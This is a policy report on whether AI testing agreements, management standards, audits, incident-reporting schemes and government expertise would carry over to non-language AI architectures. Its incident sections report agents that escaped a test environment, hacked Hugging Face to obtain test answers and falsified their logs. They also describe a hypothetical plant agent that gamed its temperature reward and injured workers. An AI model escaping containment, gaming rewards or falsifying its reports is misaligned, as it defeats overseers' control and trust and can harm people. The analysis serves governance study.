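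The institute's history is only a rough guide to how long this might take, because the models it tested could already follow instructions in English. It began pre-release testing within months of its creation and published its first technical results in May 2024. AI coding agents could now write much of the software for a new test, but checking a simulated plant against a real one would still take time. A simple first test might be ready in weeks, and a convincing one would probably take several months. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's period of access could end before the convincing test was ready.

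If the agent needed very little computing power, the institute could run many copies of it. This would speed up testing once the tests existed, but it would not help to create them.

### How quickly could a newcomer sign?

Few companies have agreements. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, nine or ten months after its creation, and renegotiated them later, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The next three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, came in May 2026. Meta, despite its size, was still missing on 24 June 2026, when the White House was urging it to submit its models for review, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

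These gaps do not show that each agreement took months to negotiate, because officials may not have approached every company at once and the new administration changed the centre's priorities. The evidence from inside companies is more precise. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. The company signed with four evaluators 65 days later, on 16 November, though Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the access fell short of the promise. Anthropic moved faster, making its commitment in September and announcing METR's access on 15 October, but its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports.

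A new company might sign a testing agreement quickly because much of the drafting is now done. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, and a start-up could begin from similar terms. The start-up would have fewer managers to consult than OpenAI, and it might want a government evaluation to show its customers. The UK institute has also formed a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, so it has experience with a company outside the small group that builds the leading chatbots.

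This is a good argument when both sides want an agreement. A few weeks is then a reasonable guess for how long it would take to reach one, although Anthropic and OpenAI were dealing with evaluators they already knew. A newcomer would face some questions that existing templates don't cover. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. A small company could not afford anything similar, and six resident evaluators would be too many for an office of 15.

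The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the executive order. Its main criticism is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Many also work on physical systems, so they might have more relevant experience for assessing a non-language agent than a team of language-model specialists.

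Existing relationships would help most if Alexander is right that a new method is likely to come from one of today's leading laboratories. Officials would already know whom to call, and the laboratory would have staff who deal with evaluators. If a company publishes its model's parameters, anyone can download and test the model without an agreement, but only after its release. Testing would be hardest to arrange with a new company that keeps its model private and does not want outsiders to examine it. In Britain, such a company could refuse, because the institute cannot compel it to cooperate.

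## Do management standards and audits hold up whatever the architecture?

Some AI rules specify how a company should look for dangers in its products but set no requirements for the products themselves. These rules would need little rewriting after a change of architecture, because a company can assign responsibilities and keep a list of risks for a robot controller as easily as for a chatbot. But the company can only list the risks it knows about. If nobody knows how a new kind of agent fails, its maker can follow every step and still miss the danger, and an auditor can correctly certify that it complied.

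### Regulating how companies plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work that they target. A technology-based rule dictates methods, such as the equipment a factory must install. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical. Management-based regulation targets planning by requiring the company to look for hazards, choose its own ways of controlling them, check that the controls work and keep records.

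Their examples include meat inspection. American inspectors traditionally judged meat by looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called HACCP. Each plant draws a flow chart of its process, lists what could go wrong at every step and finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. At each point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do after a breach. Inspectors don't have to approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, examine the records and take samples.

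Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach is most justified when the government cannot easily measure the harm companies do, and when companies vary too much, or their technology changes too quickly, for one list of required methods. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because its harms have no common unit of measurement and its methods keep changing. A duty to find and control hazards would still apply after a change of technique, but a rule requiring a particular technique, such as training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, would go out of date with it.

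The argument depends on companies knowing, or being able to find out easily, more than officials about how to prevent harm. A meat plant can choose a cooking temperature because microbiologists have measured which temperatures kill salmonella. The maker of an unfamiliar AI agent would still know more about it than the government, but perhaps not enough to set any limit.

A company also needs a reason to act on what it knows. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. A separate rule has to set which companies must plan. In US chemical safety that rule is a list of substances and quantities, and in California's AI law it is the compute threshold.

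### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international management standard for AI. The text of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is identical to it, shares its clause numbers and titles with standards for quality, security and privacy. Most of the structure therefore has nothing to do with AI in particular:

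1. The company decides which of its activities the system covers and whose interests they affect.
2. Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
3. It plans how to assess and treat AI risks, and how to assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society.
4. It provides resources, makes sure staff are competent and keeps documents under control.
5. It carries out the plans, including the risk and impact assessments.
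6. It monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top managers.
7. It corrects failures and looks for improvements.

Annex A of ISO 42001 adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*. A company may leave out a control if it justifies the decision in a statement of applicability. The maker of an agent that learns from its own actions could, for example, leave out controls on acquiring data from elsewhere.

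The standard also allows for some unfamiliar designs. According to its introduction, systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use and need special consideration. Another annex, whose headings appear in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), lists sources of risk that don't depend on text, such as the complexity of the environment, the level of automation and the readiness of the technology.

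Reasoning models were a mild first test of the standard, which came out in December 2023, nine months before o1. It did not need to be replaced. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the companion standard for auditors, still refers to the 2023 edition.

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the firms that issue certificates. Its final draft bars a certifier from advising a client on AI management or carrying out the client's internal audits. Between them, the members of the audit team must also be competent in the client's "technical area", meaning a field of AI such as computer vision or language processing, an application such as automated vehicles, or a combination. This wording would work well after a change of architecture, because a team that knew only chatbots should not qualify to certify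 the maker of a factory controller. However, the standard cannot ensure that a qualified team exists.

### Frameworks in the United States and Europe

Very little of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, depends on the type of model. The framework is voluntary and groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out where a system will operate and whom it could affect, and measuring means testing for the risks found there.

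In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. Because the profile is more specific, it is more useful to a chatbot developer, but less of it would transfer to a different architecture. One of the risks is confabulation, or confident falsehood, which NIST attributes to the way language models predict the next token. The profile also covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. An agent that takes in only video and sensor readings would need different warnings, perhaps about attackers tampering with its sensors.

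The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must consider four dangers, and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company sets risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, decides in advance which are acceptable, tests the model against them and reports to the AI Office. The capabilities it must consider include controlling physical systems, but many of the code's suggested safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests, are for models that exchange text with people.

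California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their own framework and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (parameters) from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A factory agent that blew up a plant by mistake might not fit that description, even if it killed more than 50 people.

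| Document | Parts that suit any architecture | Parts that assume a certain kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policy, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audit, correction | Controls on acquiring and preparing data |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Independence and competence of auditors | Computer vision and language processing, but only as examples |
| NIST framework | Govern, map, measure, manage | Almost none |
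| NIST generative AI profile | Security, privacy, suppliers, people's over-reliance on AI | Prompts, next-token prediction, labels for synthetic content |
| EU code, safety chapter | Risk tiers, decisions on acceptable risk, outside evaluation | Refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, chains of thought |
| SB 53 frameworks | Thresholds, annual review, incident response | Security of "model weights" |

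The word "weights" works for the reasoning-model and large non-language cases, because every neural network has them, but it could mislead in the low-compute case. If training costs almost nothing, a thief who learns the algorithm can train new weights, so a company that locked up its weights but let its researchers discuss the method freely would be protecting the less valuable secret.

### Auditing a maker of factory agents

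Suppose the British start-up that took its agent to the UK institute now sells it to chemical plants and chooses to follow all these documents. The agent still learns from experience and cannot read or write. An auditor comes to check whether the start-up is following the documents.

Much of the visit would be the same as at a chatbot company, because many of the checks don't require the auditor to understand how the agent plans. She could ask who has the authority to stop a release, then pick three recent updates at random and see whether that person approved them. She could also check who has access to the weights, whether customers know how to report a fault, and whether managers fixed the problems found in the last internal audit.

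Some of the risk assessment would also have real content, because chemical engineers know at what pressure a vessel might burst and how quickly a leak would spread. Those facts hold whether a person, ordinary software or a learned agent controls the valves.

The assessment would become thin where it reached the agent itself. The company might list the risk that the agent pursues something other than what its designers intended, and rate it "unlikely". Nobody would have a record of similar agents to compare it with. The auditor could object that the rating had no evidence behind it, but she could not supply a better one. She would have the same trouble with several other entries:

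- The company has to say what the agent might do in conditions it never met in training, but has no agreed way to describe how unusual a condition is.
- The EU code expects tiers based on capability. Existing tiers for chemical weapons mostly concern how much a model could help a person, and the company would need new ones for an agent that could do the laboratory work itself.
- Each plant's copy learns every day. The company could freeze a copy for retesting after every 500 hours of work, but it would have no reason to choose 500 over 50.

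A meat plant that left its temperature limits blank would fail a HACCP inspection. The start-up could put a number in every box, but neither it nor the auditor would know whether those numbers were safe.

### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence that compulsory planning can change results comes from pollution regulation. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied 14 American states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the early 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 plants, she compared changes at plants in those states with changes at plants elsewhere. Plants under the rules cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because companies had by then used up the cheap improvements that planning revealed.

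The true effect may have been smaller, because companies reported the releases themselves and a plant could drop out of the data by using slightly less of a chemical. The states that adopted the rules may also have differed in other ways. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted their programmes and also finds strong evidence of effects on toxic releases, including an effect from a 1990 federal pollution-prevention law.

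Studies of voluntary certificates are encouraging but harder to interpret, because well-run companies may be more likely to seek one. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,700 American facilities and found that those certified under the environmental standard ISO 14001 complied better with air-pollution law.

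These results concern frequent, measurable events in fairly well-understood industries. A plant manager who has to write a plan may notice for the first time how much solvent the plant wastes, and can measure the waste again the next year. A company cannot learn about a rare AI catastrophe this way. The studies support the modest claim that making managers look for a problem helps when they can observe it.

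### Paperwork and safety cases

Critics of management standards complain that auditors end up certifying paperwork. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the documents a company should expect to keep under ISO/IEC 42001: a policy, a risk assessment and treatment plan, impact assessments, competence records, event logs, audit reports and management review results. A company could produce all of them and still sell a dangerous product. The standard sets no common limit on risk, so two companies with very different products can hold the same certificate.

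One response is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can challenge any part of the argument.

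The start-up's main claim might be that the agent will not cause a toxic release at a given plant. It could argue that a mechanical valve, which the agent cannot control, opens before the pressure becomes dangerous. Engineers can test the valve, and the result holds for any controller. The start-up could also argue that the agent would never try to cause a release, but that would require evidence about how the agent works, which the company does not have. A safety case would at least show this difference in evidence, and the plant might decide to rely on more valves.

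*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides arguments for advanced AI along similar lines. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Arguments from outside controls transfer best between architectures, but they become harder to make as a system becomes more general, because an agent that can do almost anything has many more ways to get around the controls.

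Safety cases can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that nearly everyone involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years, so engineers could have found the fault with methods they already had. The start-up's engineers might be just as careless, or they might look hard and find nothing because the methods don't exist yet, and their report could read much the same in either case.

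### The White House accord

In September 2026 the US government made audits a central part of its approach to frontier AI. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that hears from everyone and makes sure problems get fixed.

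The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
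| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Little in the accord applies only to language models. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A factory agent that opened the wrong valve would arguably breach that requirement. If one of the six signatories changed its architecture, the teams, auditors and committees would already be in place, but AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak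 Lab have not signed.

### Who is competent to audit?

Some auditors want firmer rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Both authors would gain if companies had to use accredited firms like theirs, but their concern is reasonable because under the accord each company hires the outsider who will judge it.

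An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly selected some factories for a different system. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their factories polluted less.

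The US government could copy the assignment and the fee for any kind of AI. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two evaluators of an unfamiliar agent might not agree on what to measure, whereas a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney as the first. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and most of those systems are language models.

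Some of today's candidate auditors are certification firms, which know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Most of that skill would survive a change of architecture. Others are specialist evaluators, including those now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know far more about how models misbehave, but they learned it mainly from systems that generate text. Their independence is also disputed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some of them have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded research on AI risk.

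The most useful auditors for a factory agent might be process-safety engineers, robotics researchers and aircraft certifiers, who have spent their careers studying how machines fail in the physical world. Few of them have examined a system that learned its own goals, but ISO/IEC 42006 would let a certifier put them on a team with machine-learning specialists. A company or government could assemble that team now and have it practice on today's warehouse robots and self-driving cars.

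## Do incident reports and harm categories outlast the systems they describe?

Most AI incident forms would still work for a system that produces no language, because they mainly record who was hurt, how badly and where. They would be less helpful in explaining why the harm happened. The reporting laws also have a gap unrelated to architecture. In 2026 AI agents left a test environment and broke into another company's computers, and California officials said their law did not require a report.

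### The main schemes

A reporting scheme needs a definition of an incident, someone with a duty or a reason to report one, a form and a deadline. It also needs someone who understands the reports and can act when several point to the same fault. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the design into seven choices, beginning with the scheme's purpose.

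Two of the best-known incident reporting schemes, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, have no legal force. The first accepts submissions from anyone, which human editors review, and the second scans the news. The EU, California and New York require some companies by law to report incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions of an incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that they differ on whether an event counts if nobody was harmed.

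| Scheme | What counts | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Anyone | None |
| OECD monitor | Harm, with potential harm recorded separately as a "hazard" | Software that scans the news | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Companies that provide or use the system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
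| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The same | The model's provider | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers; the public may also report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same as in California | 72 hours |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's first annual summary of incidents is due the same day (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). In the EU, reports go to national authorities or to the AI Office, depending on the type of system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic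 Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports. If a language model and a factory agent failed in the same way, the same office might never see both reports.

The available counts of AI incidents come mostly from the news. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026). Its editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. But some of these events were old, and the editors' choice of what to research can produce clusters, such as a batch of reports from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026).

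### Categories of harm and categories of mechanism

A harm category describes what happened to somebody, such as death, fraud or a power cut, while a mechanism category describes how the system went wrong. Common mechanism categories for language models are confabulation, prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

Harm categories should last longer, because a burn is the same injury whatever caused it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that if categories based on AI methods had been written before the transformer, most incidents would now fall under "other".

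The main taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Repository has 24 categories of risk. For the large non-language case, 19 of them would make sense as they stand, including privacy, cyberattacks and weapons, overreliance, environmental harm, and AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Two would cover much less. "Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale" would shrink mainly to surveillance, and an agent that cannot speak or write could do little of what the fraud and manipulation category describes. The remaining three, which cover toxic content, false information, and pollution of the information ecosystem, would be nearly empty.

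That makes the taxonomy look about 80% transferable, but past incidents are spread unevenly across it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the taxonomy to the AI Incident Database. Of the 426 incidents it puts under malicious use, 329 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A factory agent would fit the taxonomy, but a large share of the existing records would have little to do with such an agent.

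The repository also has a causal taxonomy, which classifies harms by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether they happened before or after deployment. All three distinctions would work for any architecture. But only 2% of the recorded incidents happened before deployment, probably because journalists rarely find out what goes wrong inside a laboratory.

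Mechanism categories are still useful, even if they need replacing sooner. A regulator who knows only that a machine burned two workers cannot tell other companies what to fix. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace an agent's failure through its training, its circumstances (such as a prompt injection or the tools it could use) and its errors of understanding (such as misreading a request). They expect to revise the scheme as researchers learn more about how agents choose their actions.

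### Two failures on one form

The OECD's standard form is a good test case because other schemes may come to resemble it. The European Commission (2025) wants its incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields, seven of them compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

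One of the two events here is real. In summer 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to get the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an outside investigation found the agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

The other event is invented. The British start-up's agent runs a chemical plant, and its reward depends partly on keeping a vessel below a set temperature. It learns to direct coolant past the sensor, which keeps the reading low while the rest of the vessel overheats. A pipe bursts and seriously burns two workers.

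| Field | OpenAI's agents | The plant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the incident | Direct cause | Direct cause |
| Type of harm | Economic or property | Physical, and economic or property |
| Who was affected | Business | Workers and business |
| Autonomy | High | High |
| Breadth of deployment | No good option, because this was an internal test | Narrow |
| Name and version | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Fails: the plant's copy changes every day |
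| Link to training data | The company can answer | Fails: the agent learned from its own actions |
| Steps to reproduce | Run the same models on the same test | Fails, unless the company saved a copy from just before the accident |

The other 21 fields, such as country and industry, work for both events. So 26 of the 29 fields work for the plant agent, including all seven compulsory ones. Two of the three failures happen because the agent keeps learning and the third because it never had a data set; none happens because it cannot write. If the start-up had stopped the agent's learning before selling it, only the training data field would fail.

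The form does not explain the accident, though. It has a field for whether and how the incident is linked to the AI model. The start-up could tick the box and describe what the agent did with the coolant, but it might not know what in the agent's training or internal workings had produced the habit. The scheme by Ezell and colleagues would help a little more because it has an entry for the learning method, but its entries for prompt injections and misread requests would be blank.

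California and New York require much shorter reports, which depend even less on architecture. CounselStack's copy of SB 53 lists four required items for California: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four for New York. These items would suit any AI system, but officials would learn very little about the system from them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, would also ask how hard the test environment was to escape, how the company detected the breach, how long it took to respond, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Most of these questions are not specific to AI and would also apply to an accident at a chemical plant.

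### Which incidents reach the government

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four kinds require actual harm:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury.
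- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face case, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought it could be argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but that it would be much harder to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. At a hearing in August, an official from California's emergency services office said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the law did not cover similar cases at Anthropic and Meta either.

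Other schemes treated the same event differently. The OECD's monitor recorded it as an incident, not merely a hazard, in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers it reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act does not say exactly how serious an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but it filed none about another incident that the Commission knew of.

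The chemical plant accident would meet the harm tests more easily, because it injured two people. The EU deadline would be 15 days if the agent counted as a high-risk system. The start-up would probably have no duty to report in California, because its agent is unlikely to have been trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model.

If an operator had noticed the heat and shut the plant down in time, the EU's definition probably wouldn't cover the event, because it mostly ignores near misses. California's deception category would be hard to apply even if the agent were a frontier model. The agent would leave a record of valves and temperatures but no written reasoning, so investigators would struggle to show whether it had deceived anyone or had just learned which actions produced a reward.

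A better trigger would not require settling that question first. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a safety or security failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three of the year's incidents as cases where a model crossed the boundaries set for it and acted on real systems without specific permission. Both descriptions fit the near miss at the plant. A rule based on them would produce more reports, some trivial, so regulators would need the power to adjust it.

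Changing California's law has some support. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

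### Aviation reports and software flaws

Older reporting schemes have survived large changes in technology. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports since 1976, a period in which airlines adopted computerised cockpits and satellite navigation. It now also takes reports from drone operators. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), a paper on incident reporting in finance, explains that pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses without fear of discipline, except for gross negligence. NASA runs the system, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

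Much of each aviation report is the pilot's own account, which does not go out of date when the instruments change. Aviation also has a stable idea of a near miss, because two aircraft that pass too close together are in danger whatever engines they use. General-purpose AI has no equivalent concept, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that it also lacks specialist investigators like those in aviation.

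Software security has one list for specific flaws and another for the kinds of mistake that cause them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the non-profit organisation MITRE has maintained since 1999, gives each publicly known flaw a number that does not depend on any theory of what went wrong. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) treats CVE as a model for AI incident records, because the number lets different organisations confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, classifies the underlying mistakes, such as failing to check the length of an input.

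CVE has needed little revision. Its numbers had room for only 9,999 flaws a year, so MITRE lengthened them in 2014, and anyone whose software expected four digits had to update it. CWE has needed much more revision. MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020 and an entry for prompt injection in 2024, about two years after security researchers named the problem. MITRE could keep the old entries because programmers still make those mistakes. Both lists still need people to maintain them, and in April 2025 the US government waited until the last moment to renew the contract that pays for CVE.

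There seems to be no published figure for how much work such revisions take, but we can estimate it roughly for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes an early scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, in which two people classified each incident independently. If each person took half an hour per incident, reclassifying about 1,600 incidents would take 1,600 hours, or a little less than one person's working year. Even that may be more than a small project can manage. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any one taxonomy to the whole database.

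Language models could make reclassifying incident reports much less work. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers, as part of a project that already uses such models to sort incidents under five taxonomies. If reclassification becomes easy, whether today's categories last will matter less than whether the original reports contain enough detail to reclassify. A report with a full description might, unlike one that only has a box ticked "other".

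### What old incidents can teach about a new system

Incident counts for language models, however complete, would largely fail to describe systems with a different architecture. Mengesha and colleagues explain that an incident count mixes three things: how many people use a system, how often it harms them, and how much of the harm gets reported. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million each year, and a tenth of the cases reach a database. The database would receive 50 reports a year. Now suppose an agent runs 20 industrial plants, one in ten has a serious accident each year, and every accident is reported. The database would receive only two reports a year, even though the agent is far more dangerous wherever it is used.

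Some qualitative lessons carry over. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent scored points by circling and hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. It used no language, yet its failure resembles that of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which also pursued a high score in a way nobody wanted. An engineer who knew about both cases would have a reason to check whether the plant agent could influence its own sensor, but she would have to work out how it might do so without help from the archive.

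Lessons about companies are probably more reliable. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, about two months before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Any company can learn from that kind of delay, regardless of the type of system it builds.

Supporters of incident reporting can also answer that its lasting value is the duty to report and people's trust that reporting is safe. A study of AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Many of today's monitors scan text and would need replacing for a different kind of AI, but employees could still call the same telephone number to report a concern. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI while it runs, points out that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate. It argues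 that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also cites a proposal to separate reporting from legal liability under the EU Act.

This argument is persuasive for aviation, where trust took decades to build, but less so for AI, where there is not yet much trust to carry over. In August, the chair of a California legislative committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Pilots also have an incentive to report, because a report can protect them from a penalty. The European Commission could offer something similar now that it can impose fines, but a California company that has no duty to report an incident gains little from a promise of leniency.

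New companies would have the least reason to take part. An engineer at the start-up who noticed the false temperature reading would have to know that a reporting channel existed and that it accepted cases like hers. California's channel is open to the public, but only for incidents involving frontier models. She would also have to believe that she would not be fired for making a report.

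## How much of what government AI staff know is specific to language models?

Incident reports, audits and pre-release tests are only useful if somebody in government can understand them. Most of what today's staff know would still be useful after a change of architecture. The main exceptions are skill at prompting and some knowledge of how transformers work internally. If the next change is several years away, governments will probably lose more knowledge through ordinary staff departures than the change makes obsolete.

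### Who works there

The UK's AI Security Institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its progress report, and now says it has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees of all kinds in May, so these figures are approximate. If the institute's own figures are right, about 70% of its technical staff have been there less than three years. The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

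*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had earlier reported more than 125 staff and a plan to add 35 by the end of that year, so either recruitment fell short or people left. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), published the same month, lists about 40 openings expected during 2027, some of which may be the same posts.

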